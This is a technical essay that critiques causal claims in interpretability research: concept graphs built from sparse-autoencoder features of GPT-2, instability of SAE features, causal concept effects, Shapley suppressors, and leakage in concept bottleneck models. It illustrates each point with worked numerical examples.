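Meherab and colleagues compute a Causal Fidelity Score to show that the arrows are causal. They take the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and pair each with a randomly chosen feature. For each feature in a pair, they set its activation to 0 and calculate the average change in the predicted activations of the features it points to. Then they divide the well-connected feature's result by the random one's. The score, the average of these 20 ratios, was 5.65, compared with 1.03 when both features in a pair were random.

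The score sets the feature to 0 in the fitted equation CW without running GPT-2 again, so it isn't an ablation of GPT-2. Because the equation is linear, removing feature i changes the prediction for feature j by exactly the weight on the arrow from i to j times the activation of i. The search has already fitted that weight, so the score only compares parts of the graph with each other. It shows that features with many outgoing arrows have larger fitted weights or activations than random features, many of which have no outgoing arrows.

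Those features without arrows inflate the score. Their effect is 0, and to avoid dividing by zero, the formula replaces any value below 0.001 with 0.001. It also caps each ratio at 10. If half the ratios hit the cap and the other half averaged 1.3, the score would be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap and conclude that the true value is even higher, but a ratio at the cap may mean only that the random feature had no arrows to follow. It is also puzzling that the baseline, which compares pairs of random features, averages 1.03 on all three benchmarks. If many random features have no outgoing arrows, those pairs should often hit the cap too.

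The score could not detect a reversed arrow. If the search drew an arrow from feature A to feature B when B actually influenced A, the calculation would still set A to 0 in the equation, B's predicted value would change by the fitted amount, and the score would count this as an effect of A. If someone reversed every arrow in the graph, the features with the most incoming arrows would become those with the most outgoing arrows, and these new top features would probably beat random ones too. Meherab and colleagues found that the score fell to about 4.2 when they dropped the penalty for loops, and they took this as a sign that the penalty helps recover the right causal order. The drop can't show that, because the calculation doesn't include any measurement of the right order.

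A more basic problem with reading these arrows as effects inside GPT-2 is that all 64 features come from the same layer. The model computes that layer from earlier ones, so setting one feature to 0 would leave the others in the layer unchanged. As a claim about the network, an arrow between two of them is therefore wrong in either direction. Their correlations come from earlier layers and from the questions, and partly from the SAE, which lets exactly 13 features be active, so one feature can displace another. A diagram with only curved arrows would describe this better. To find the features' real effects, a researcher would have to ablate them in layer 12 and measure what changes in later layers or in the output.

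### Arrows that depend on the units

A search that minimises squared error has another weakness, which concerns the scale of the variables. Take two variables with a correlation of r and consider the arrow X → Y. Nothing explains X, so its whole variance counts as error, while the arrow explains a share r² of the variance of Y. Apart from the penalties, the total error is

error of X → Y = var(X) + (1 − r²) × var(Y)

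and for Y → X the two variances change places. With r = 0.6, a variance of 1 for X and a variance of 4 for Y, the errors are 3.56 for X → Y and 4.64 for Y → X, so the search prefers the arrow from X to Y. If someone now measures Y in units four times as large, its variance drops to 0.25. The errors become 1.16 and 0.89, and the arrow turns round. After standardising, both are 1.64 and there is nothing to choose between them. The method tends to point arrows at whichever variable has the larger variance.

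*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that this had misled researchers about how well some search methods work. In the usual simulated test data, each variable adds its own noise to what it receives, so variances tend to grow along the arrows. Several methods that minimise an error of this kind had done very well on such data, but a simple procedure that sorts variables by variance could match them. After Reisach and colleagues standardised the data, the methods no longer recovered the true diagram or even one of its equivalents.

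The search that produced the GPT-2 graphs minimises the same kind of error, and Meherab and colleagues describe no step that puts the features on a common scale. Some of their arrows may therefore point from weakly varying features to strongly varying ones only because the features differ in scale. Standardising the activations and repeating the search would show how many arrows reverse, but not which of the remaining arrows are right.

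### Fixing the beginning and the end

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, June 2026) presents a graph meant to show how a language model goes from a text to a classification, for example from a patient's description of symptoms to "migraine", "sinusitis" or "influenza". Some of its arrows are based on the order of events. The model itself proposes the concepts in the graph, such as sensitivity to light. For each text, it then records whether each concept is present and which diagnoses the concept supports.

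Ordinary texts contain few combinations of concepts, so the model also rewrites them one concept at a time. It might turn "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" into a complaint about a headache since this morning. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues keep a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. They repeat this in long chains, pool the accepted texts, and run a search method that allows loops on them.

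The graph must satisfy three constraints. The text has only outgoing arrows, the prediction has only incoming arrows, and the text can affect the prediction only through the concepts. These constraints fix the direction of every arrow that touches the text or the prediction, but not of arrows between concepts. If the graph has an arrow from "headache" to "sensitivity to light", the search determined its direction, and all the difficulties that Freedman described apply.

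The constraint on the text is safe, because a model's answer cannot change the question it has already received. The constraint on the prediction is more doubtful. The model records its concepts in response to a separate request, which requires it to state which diagnoses each concept supports. It may well choose migraine first and then interpret the symptoms to match. Then the arrow should run from the diagnosis to the concept, which the constraint forbids.

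The remaining constraint, which rules out a direct arrow from the text to the prediction, affects the graph even more. Suppose the model diagnoses directly from the text and, when asked, also lists concepts directly from the text, but never uses them for the diagnosis. The true diagram is then a fork, with the text as a common cause of the concepts and the diagnosis, so the two would still be correlated. Because the constraint forbids an arrow from the text to the diagnosis, this correlation has to be drawn as arrows from the concepts to the diagnosis. Readers who want to know whether changing a concept would change the diagnosis would see a chain from text to concepts to diagnosis, which wrongly implies that it would.

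Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues have no true graph to compare with, so they test whether a node's parents, the variables with arrows into it, predict it better than other sets of concepts do, and find that they do. For Gemini-2-Flash, the parents of the diagnosis predict it with 67% accuracy, against an average of 61% for sets that lack at least one parent. The parents of the prediction were among the three best sets in at least half the trials for every model and task, far above the 12% expected by chance. This is decent evidence that the search found concepts associated with the model's answers.

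An effect can predict its cause better than the cause's own causes do, so predictive accuracy is not evidence about direction. If the true chain is X → Y → Z, with correlations of 0.5 between X and Y and 0.6 between Y and Z, then Z predicts Y better than Y's true parent, X, does. A test of how well parents predict Y would therefore favour the reversed chain. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues also show that the graph stops changing as they add more rewritten texts, but a search can settle just as firmly on a wrong arrow.

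The rewritten texts could support a more direct test. Each accepted rewrite changes one concept and leaves most of the others the same, so a researcher can compare the model's predictions before and after. If removing the sensitivity to light from a text often changes the answer from "migraine" to something else, that is evidence that changing the text changes the answer, and obtaining it does not require searching for a diagram or choosing among equivalent ones. It would not show that the model's recorded concept played any part, since the new wording could have affected the answer directly.

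## When the evidence does not fix an edge's strength

An investigator who knows which way every arrow points may still be unable to work out the number on each one, called its coefficient. A coefficient is identified if the evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. If more than one value remains, no statistical method can pick out the right one, because all the remaining values fit the data equally well.

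### Counting equations and unknowns

Each correlation gives the investigator one equation, and each coefficient is one unknown. The three-variable example from the first section had three of each, so the investigator could solve for all the coefficients. Wright's guinea pig data gave him fewer equations than unknowns, so he took the remaining equations from Mendel's laws.

A hidden confounder adds an unknown without adding an equation. Let b be the coefficient on an arrow from schooling (X) to income (Y), and let c be the part of their correlation that comes from family background and other unmeasured common causes. Then

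r(X, Y) = b + c

If the correlation is 0.5, b could be 0.5 with no confounding, 0.3 with c = 0.2, 0 with c = 0.5, or −0.2 with c = 0.7. The correlation does not rule out any value of b, because c could always be 0.5 − b.

An instrument can restore the answer. This is a variable that affects X, has nothing to do with the hidden common causes, and affects Y only through X. Imagine a lottery that pays for an extra year of school. Chance decides who wins, so winning (Z) is unrelated to family background. If a is the coefficient on the arrow from Z to X, there are two new equations and only one new unknown:

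r(Z, X) = a

r(Z, Y) = a × b

Suppose these correlations are 0.4 and 0.12. Then b = 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3, and c = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Investigators usually do this with two regressions, as *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) describes. They first regress X on Z, then regress Y on the values of X that the first regression predicts. Those predicted values vary only with the lottery, so the hidden causes of schooling no longer bias the estimate.

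These three correlations can't show whether the lottery is a good instrument. Perhaps some winners use the money they would have spent on fees to buy a car, which helps them get a better job. If this route adds 0.04 to the correlation between winning and income, the true b is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.4 = 0.2, not 0.3. The error in b is 0.04 / a, so it would be 0.8 if the lottery barely affected schooling and a were 0.05. If a were 0, the last equation would become 0 = 0 and b could be anything, so having enough equations is necessary but not sufficient to determine b.

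A large sample doesn't help when a coefficient is not identified. The standard error of a correlation of 0.5 is about 0.075 with 100 people and below 0.001 with a million, but even a very precise estimate that b + c = 0.5 doesn't determine how to divide the 0.5 between b and c. A good fit doesn't help either, since every possible division reproduces the correlation exactly.

More data can help when a coefficient is identified but its estimate is imprecise. Freedman's *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* discusses Gibson's path model of political repression in the United States during the McCarthy era. In the model, arrows run to each state's repressive laws from the tolerance of its elites (−0.35) and of its ordinary citizens (−0.06). Gibson concluded that the elites were responsible. But the two kinds of tolerance were correlated, and Gibson had data on elites for only 26 states. Freedman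 points out that the difference between the two coefficients was not statistically significant. Data on more states would have made the estimates more precise, although the country had only 48 at the time.

### Concepts that always occur together

The same problem arises when a researcher fits a simple model to a network's behaviour. Suppose the researcher has a collection of photographs and the network's zebra scores, but no access to its insides. Stripes and grass always occur together in these photographs. The score is 2 when both are present and 0 when neither is. The researcher fits

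score = w1 × stripes + w2 × grass

The data give only one equation for the weights, w1 + w2 = 2. These three solutions predict every photograph in the collection perfectly:

| Weights on stripes and grass | Both present | Only stripes | Only grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Another million photographs of the same kind would not distinguish the three pairs of weights, but one photograph of a zebra on bare concrete could. Fitting software may still return a single answer. For example, many programs penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for the other two, so they would choose (1, 1). That choice comes from the penalty, so it is not evidence about the network.

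If the correlation between stripes and grass were 0.99 instead of 1, the weights would be identified. But their standard errors would be about 7 times as large as with unrelated concepts, so the researcher would need about 50 times as many photographs for the same precision.

Unlike a society, a network has weights that someone can read. If "stripes" and "grass" are concept scores in a bottleneck model with a linear final layer, the weights on them are the strengths of their edges to the output. This is true even if the two concepts always occurred together in the training photographs, because training still gave each concept a weight. A second network trained on the same photographs might have different weights.

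This solution requires access to the weights, which many companies don't give to outsiders. It also requires each concept to correspond to something separate inside the network. If the nodes are labels that people attached to photographs, the network has no weight from a label to the score. A researcher could look for a concept vector for each label, but if stripes and grass always appear together in the example pictures, both concepts get the same vector. The researcher then needs new pictures that show one without the other.

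Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed in *ICON decomposition* that correlated concepts can mislead an audit of a real classifier. They trained a network to detect skin cancer using photographs that lacked one artefact, the view through a microscope lens, so the network could not learn to associate it with melanoma. They then added the artefact to some of the melanoma photographs used for the audit, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. They measured the artefact's importance with a linear probe, a simple classifier for detecting a concept from a layer's activations. The measured importance rose with the correlation, reaching up to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes.

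Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. When several concepts could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the strongest contributor. With ICON, the artefact's importance stayed below 1% in the last two layers in every audit. ICON also did well on simulated images, where the researchers knew each concept's true importance. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong), its error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22, against 0.39 for the best of seven other methods.

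These are good results, but the rule for shared variation is still an assumption. It suits cases like the simulation, where only 15 of 100 concepts affected the network and many of the others were just correlated with those 15. If a network relied equally on stripes and grass, and the two nearly always occurred together, the rule would assign their shared variation to whichever concept scored slightly higher.

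### More than one list of features

Even a researcher who can read every weight has to decide what the nodes are. Take a layer with two units whose activations on some input are (1, 1), and let the weights from these units to a class score be (1, 2). The score is 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. To draw a concept graph, the researcher writes the activations as a sum of features, and the edge from each feature is its contribution to the score. There are many ways to do this:

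| Features and how active they are | Edges to the score | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0, 1) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 × (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| 1 × (1, −1) and 2 × (0, 1) | −1 and 4 | 3 |

All three lists reproduce the activations and the score exactly. The first has two features that raise the score, the second has one, and the third has a feature that lowers it. The network's weights are the same in every row, so they don't show which list is right. Ablation doesn't either, because removing (1, 1) lowers the score by 3, removing (0, 1) from the first list lowers it by 2, and both results are correct.

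An SAE chooses among such lists by preferring ones in which few features are active at once. On this input it would favour the single feature (1, 1). Mathematicians have worked out when such a preference leaves only one answer. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives one condition, which uses the "spark" of a list of features: the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others. If

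spark > 2m

then there is at most one way to write any activation with m or fewer active features. The list (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) has a spark of 3, because the third feature is the sum of the first two but no feature is a multiple of another. Since 3 is greater than 2, an activation that needs only one feature can be written with one feature in only one way. But 3 is not greater than 4, so the guarantee fails when two features may be active, and (1, 1) can indeed be written either as itself or as (1, 0) plus (0, 1).

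This guarantee applies to a list that someone already has. Finding the right list from activations alone requires stronger assumptions, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the lists that SAEs learn meet even the weaker conditions for this guarantee. Researchers have therefore tested the question directly by training several SAEs on the same network and comparing their features.

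*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. It matches features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two features that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 (43%) had a similarity of 0.7 or less with every feature in a 768-feature SAE. An earlier post on this work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), gives the share as 35% in its summary, but the counts in the post also give 43%.

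Most of the unmatched features carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. When the researchers added the 657 features to the smaller SAE one at a time, 628 made its reconstruction of GPT-2's activations more accurate. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". A concept graph based on the smaller SAE would have no node for that phrase, and so no edge from it, regardless of how GPT-2 uses the phrase.

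A larger SAE can also merge features that a smaller one keeps separate. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". This is the difference between the first two rows of the table above. The larger SAE better satisfies the preference for few active features, but its graph would not show that "blue" contributes to the score in the same way for squares and circles.

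Leask and colleagues found signs of such merging in a larger SAE for GPT-2, with 49,152 features. They trained a second SAE to rewrite those features as sums of simpler ones, and it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and "German". The simpler parts explained only about 55% of the variation among the original features, so a large part of what the larger SAE had learned did not break down this way. They conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of features, and they advise choosing a size to suit the task.

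The features can also differ between SAEs of the same size. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its members were similar both in what activated them and in what they added to the reconstruction. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42% of them for the small language model Pythia 160M, and two with 131,000 features shared 30% for Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

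Leask and colleagues had found a much better match, 94%, between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Differences between the SAEs in the two studies probably explain the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs shared more features, as did SAEs trained with an older kind of sparsity penalty that Leask and colleagues used. They also found that some features in only one SAE had clear and accurate descriptions, so a node being easy to name is not evidence that another training run would have produced it.

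How much this matters for a graph depends on what the unstable features do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for the less frequent activity.

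Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space, so the SAEs were largely dividing up one region in different ways. In the table above, the first and third lists both cover the whole plane, and their edges differ but add up to 3 in each case. A researcher who gets different features from each seed could therefore draw one edge from the whole group, and its number would be much more reproducible than those on the separate edges.

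Training several SAEs with different random seeds and keeping only the features that reappear would make a concept graph depend less on chance. It would not prove that the network uses those features as separate units, because every SAE is trained to keep few features active. If that training favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, it may do so with every seed.

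Networks that reason with named concepts can have a similar problem. Suppose engineers fix the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" and train a network to detect the two concepts, using only the correct decisions as feedback. The network could label every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian, yet still make every decision correctly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) states the general result that when different combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, perfect answers do not determine which concept detector the network has learned.

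### Changing the picture

The edges so far concern activations or labels, but people often want to know what would happen if something in the photograph were different. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, made an early attempt to define this. Their measure is

CaCE = average score with the concept put into the picture − average score with it taken out

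where everything else in the picture stays the same. Their motivating example is a classifier that recognises bicycles without relying on cars, although the two tend to appear together in its training photographs.

The researchers tested the idea on pictures of a single red or green bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. Because a computer drew the pictures, they could change only the colour and measure its true effect on the classifier's score. They compared that effect with the difference in average score between red and green bars, with the TCAV score, and with an estimate from a generative model that had learned to draw such pictures.

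| Red among horizontal and vertical bars | True effect of colour | Plain difference | TCAV | Generative model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The first row is the most informative because the classifier ignored colour, yet both the plain difference and TCAV made colour look relevant. TCAV was not designed to measure the size of an effect, so its high scores in the other rows are less of a failure.

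The generative model did well here, but it also has an identification problem. If it was trained on photographs in which cars and bicycles appear together, it may add a car when it generates a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checks, such as confirming that an irrelevant concept has an effect close to zero. A second version of their estimate, which started from existing pictures and changed their colour, gave 0.04 in the row where the true effect was 0.39. Without the true effects from the drawing program, nobody could have been sure which version was more accurate.

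Reading the classifier's weights would not solve this, because they show how the score depends on the pixels but not which pixels would change if a car were absent. An instrument might help in principle, and *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* proposes using the class label as one. Its method predicts the concepts from the label and uses those predictions in a bottleneck model in place of the original concepts. This removes the influence of hidden causes that affect both the image and its concept labels, provided the class is unrelated to those causes. That condition would often fail for zebras, because the class is related to the savanna background.

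CaCE begins with a change in the picture but ends with the classifier's score, so it is still a claim about the network.

### The breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

A claim about the world can be wrong even when every number in the network is known and there is no hidden confounder. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a blood test for diabetes. A patient has eaten breakfast before the test, against the doctor's instructions, and the measured glucose is

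G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who has it.

Two patients each have a glucose of 133. One ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, which explains a level of only 93, and diabetes would account for exactly the missing 40. The other ate 100 grams, which explains 125, and noise can easily account for the other 8. The probability of diabetes is 99.8% for the first patient and about 0.1% for the second. Once the glucose level is known, eating more carbohydrate makes diabetes less likely because it offers another explanation for the high reading.

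Glucose is a collider here, so holding it fixed creates a negative correlation between breakfast and diabetes. Statisticians call breakfast a suppressor, a variable that helps a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another variable. An ideal predictor would calculate

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × G − 0.16 × C − constant

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of diabetes to the probability of no diabetes. If a network computed the log-odds as its class score, a concept graph would have an edge of −0.16 from breakfast to "diabetes". The edge is absurd as a claim about the world, but it correctly describes the network, since raising C and leaving G alone lowers the score.

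It is also a poor guide to how the network would respond to a real breakfast. Each extra gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the score and cancels the −0.16. Changing what the patient eats therefore has no effect on the score on average, even though changing only the number typed into the network does.

Martin and Haufe criticize Shapley values, a popular measure of each input's importance. An input's Shapley value is the average change in a model's prediction when that input is added, taken over all possible sets of the other inputs. Breakfast on its own does not change the prediction, but it lowers the predicted risk when added to a high glucose reading, so its average is not zero. In another of their examples, a high body mass index on its own goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but it seems to lower the risk when the model also uses two measures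 of blood sugar.

Looking at one input at a time would avoid this error but miss inputs that are predictive only in combination. For example, if the answer is 1 whenever two coins match, neither coin alone predicts it, but the two together predict it perfectly. Martin and Haufe therefore still consider combinations of inputs, but their version of the Shapley value treats the glucose level as set by an experimenter, rather than as observed. Setting glucose cuts the arrows into it, so it no longer connects breakfast with diabetes, and the importance of breakfast becomes zero.

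Calculating this requires the causal diagram, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that finding a valid one is hard and often takes expert knowledge. The corrected values also don't measure what would happen if someone changed the input. Glucose keeps a high positive importance because it is a good sign of diabetes, but in this example diabetes causes high glucose, not the reverse. A patient who lowered the reading by skipping breakfast would be just as likely to have the disease.

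### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability researchers state three things with every claim. The first is the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know. The second is the class of interventions, the kinds of changes to the network that the claim is about. The third is the equivalence class, the set of alternative explanations that their evidence cannot exclude.

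The main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, those activations affect refusal on the prompts that the researchers tried. They may not be the only route to refusal, though, and the effect may not persist with new kinds of prompts. If a sparse autoencoder achieves low reconstruction error with few active features, its list of features is a good solution, but other lists may be equally good.

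Under the proposal, instead of writing "stripes matter" about an edge from stripes to "zebra", a researcher might write that the edge is the average fall in the zebra score over 5,000 named photographs when one SAE feature is set to its average, and that an SAE trained with another seed might divide the same activations differently. Each of these details can change the number, so a reader who lacks one can't be sure what the number means.

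One objection is that many methods work without any such guarantee. Joshi and colleagues note that chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts taken from a network, and that researchers have made models refuse requests by adding a vector to their activations. Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers argue for judging methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, it hardly matters whether a list of features is unique if using it accomplishes the task.

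Joshi and colleagues answer that success in one setting may not carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on unfamiliar data. They argue that researchers who know which assumption identified a quantity know what to check before relying on it elsewhere. In the zebra example, a model with weights (1, 1) on stripes and grass would predict the network's scores perfectly until the photographs included a zebra in a concrete enclosure. Researchers who had worked out that the data fixed only the sum of the weights would have known to test that case.

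This is a strong answer for networks that people will use in new conditions, but it doesn't show that a formal guarantee is always necessary. The guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail, and a researcher who can photograph zebras on concrete may learn more from the photographs than from a proof. Joshi and colleagues also say that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict failures.

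The degree of identification needed depends on the task. Steering a model's behaviour may require only the right group of features, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual ones. For the activation (1, 1), the total contribution of 3 is enough to show how much the two units together add to the score. Someone who wants to remove one feature and keep the rest must first justify a particular list of features.

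## Whether a node measures what its name says

An arrow in a diagram can have the right direction and the right number but still mislead readers if the variable at one end has the wrong name. People choose these names, and different names would not change the arithmetic.

### Hope's school variable

Freedman raised this problem about the variable Hope called education. In the Scottish data, it recorded which track a boy took, and tracks 1 and 3 differed in whether he completed the course. Completing a course takes ability and character, so the variable partly measured those traits. Hope wanted to separate what boys brought to school from what they got out of it, but the variable mixed the two.

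Some readers questioned this point, so Freedman gave an extreme example. If the education column really contained scores from a second IQ test, form M instead of form L, the analysis would run as before but would have nothing to do with education.

The result could look normal. Suppose each form correlates 0.9 with a boy's ability, with unrelated errors, and ability correlates 0.5 with his later occupation. The two forms then correlate 0.81 with each other and 0.45 with occupation. Regressing occupation on both forms gives each a coefficient of 0.45 / 1.81, or about 0.25. The diagram therefore has an arrow of 0.81 from IQ to "education" and one of 0.25 from "education" to occupation, although the data contain nothing about schools.

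Freedman also considered a milder case, in which the school variable is a mixture of IQ and the quality of the schooling. The estimates are then biased by an amount that depends on the unknown mixture. If the variable is a simple average of the two, for example, the coefficients could change like this:

| Arrow | True coefficient | Estimate using the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQ → schooling | 0.40 | 0.84 |
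| Schooling → occupation | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| IQ → occupation | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The first row matters most for Hope, who called Scotland more meritocratic than the United States because IQ had a large effect on education there. A school variable that partly measures ability would inflate that effect. The American variable, years of school completed, probably also partly measures ability, and nobody knows which country's estimate is further off.

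### Several measurements of one thing

Users of structural equation models have a partial answer, which is to treat education as a latent variable and measure it in several ways. By Wright's rule, the correlation between two measurements is then the product of the coefficients on the arrows that lead to them. Four measurements have six correlations but only four coefficients, so the data can contradict the model. If one latent variable accounts for all the correlations, then

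r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first two measurements, and so on.

The measurement part of a structural equation model would probably have revealed that the second IQ test was grouped with the wrong variables. Form M would correlate much more strongly with form L than with class sizes or teachers' qualifications, so a model that grouped it with them would fit badly. A model that treated both forms as measurements of one ability would also recover the true correlation between that ability and occupation, since 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. Researchers value this correction for measurement error. In 29 of the 72 articles that Breckler reviewed, they fitted only the measurement part.

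Freedman replied that latent variables add "yet another layer of assumptions", namely that there are repeated measurements and that each is linearly related to the latent variable. He thought this only moved the difficulties somewhere less accessible. That is a little harsh, because data can refute the equation above but not most assumptions about omitted causes.

But passing the test shows only that a single common cause could explain the correlations, not what that cause is. A researcher might measure "quality of schooling" by attendance, completed homework, exam marks and whether pupils finish the course. The model could fit all four measures perfectly because they all depend on the pupils' diligence, and it would fit just as well if the node were named "diligence".

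Breckler calls this mistake the nominalistic fallacy. Inventing a latent variable to explain some correlations doesn't guarantee that the variable exists or that anyone understands it. He lists the fallacy among logical problems of the kind Cliff (1983) discussed in *Some Cautions Concerning the Application of Causal Modeling Methods*. Cliff warned generally that people who take the results of such models literally can reach conclusions of questionable value. To check the name, an investigator has to find cases in which one candidate cause changes and the others don't, such as a school that gets better teachers but keeps the same pupils.

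### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

The names in a concept bottleneck model look safer because training corrects the network's score for a concept such as "striped" whenever it disagrees with a person's label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that this forces the score to contain the concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information, which researchers call leakage.

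Leakage is easiest to see with soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a network gives "striped" a score of 0.95 for zebras, 0.85 for tigers, and 0.05 for horses and lions. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no. But the final layer can use the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 to tell zebras from tigers, which it couldn't do if it knew only that both are striped.

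How much leaks depends on how engineers train the network. The original paper, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), compares three methods. In independent training, the final layers learn from people's concept labels. In sequential training, they learn from the scores of a concept network that has already finished training. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

error on the class + λ × error on the concepts

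where λ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training gives the network a direct incentive to leak, because anything in the concept scores that helps predict the class lowers the first term.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this with networks that predicted the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays. They jointly trained networks with only one of ten medical concepts, so all the information had to pass through a single number. For comparison, they also predicted severity from the true value of the same concept. The typical error of those predictions was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while that of the jointly trained networks was between 0.44 and 0.50. A jointly trained network with all ten concepts did only slightly better, at 0.42. The single number must therefore have contained much more information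 about severity than the concept it was named after.

Sequential training seemed much safer in this experiment, with errors close to those from the true concept. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it can leak too. They used pictures of handwritten digits without any 4s or 5s, and chose the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every picture. A second network then predicted from the two concept scores whether each digit was odd or even. It could only have guessed from the true labels, with 50% accuracy, but it reached 69% using the scores.

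The concept network's scores leaked information about whether a digit was odd, although nobody had trained it to recognise odd numbers. This happened because a soft score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it measures how much a digit looks like a 4, and some digits look more like a 4 than others do.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. They generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no properties and a class that was positive if at least two were true. Someone who knows only two of the properties has to guess whenever exactly one of them is true, so the best possible AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) is 0.875. A jointly trained model with nodes for only two properties reached 0.999. Each node also predicted the missing property, which had nothing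 to do with the node's name, with an AUC of about 0.75.

This leakage can also distort the edges. In these experiments, the final part of the model made one named property look more important than it was in the true rule. Adding a spare, unnamed node didn't solve the problem, because the missing property didn't consistently end up there.

A network can learn a concept without using the part of the picture that the name refers to. Margeloiu and colleagues examined "leg colour" in a network for identifying birds, using several methods that highlight the pixels a score is sensitive to. None of the methods highlighted the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may be unreliable for this kind of network, but the training data could also explain the result. Every bird of a species had the same concept labels, so a network that recognised the species could get the leg colour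 right without looking at the legs.

### Measuring and repairing leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a concept score tells about the class than the true concept does:

leakage = max(0, [I(score, class) − I(concept, class)] / H(class))

H is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much knowing the score or the concept reduces it. If the four animals above are equally common, H is 2 bits. Knowing whether an animal is striped leaves two possibilities and so removes 1 bit. The leaky score identifies zebras and tigers exactly but leaves two possibilities for the other animals, so it removes 1.5 bits on average. The leakage is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25. A similar measure compares how much two concept scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

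A network can identify every concept correctly and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of simple shapes, and both identified the concepts with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one network predicted the class as well as a final part trained on true concepts would. The other did 67 percentage points worse, because it had relied on information that the true values did not contain. Across eight datasets, networks with higher leakage tended to do worse in this test, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

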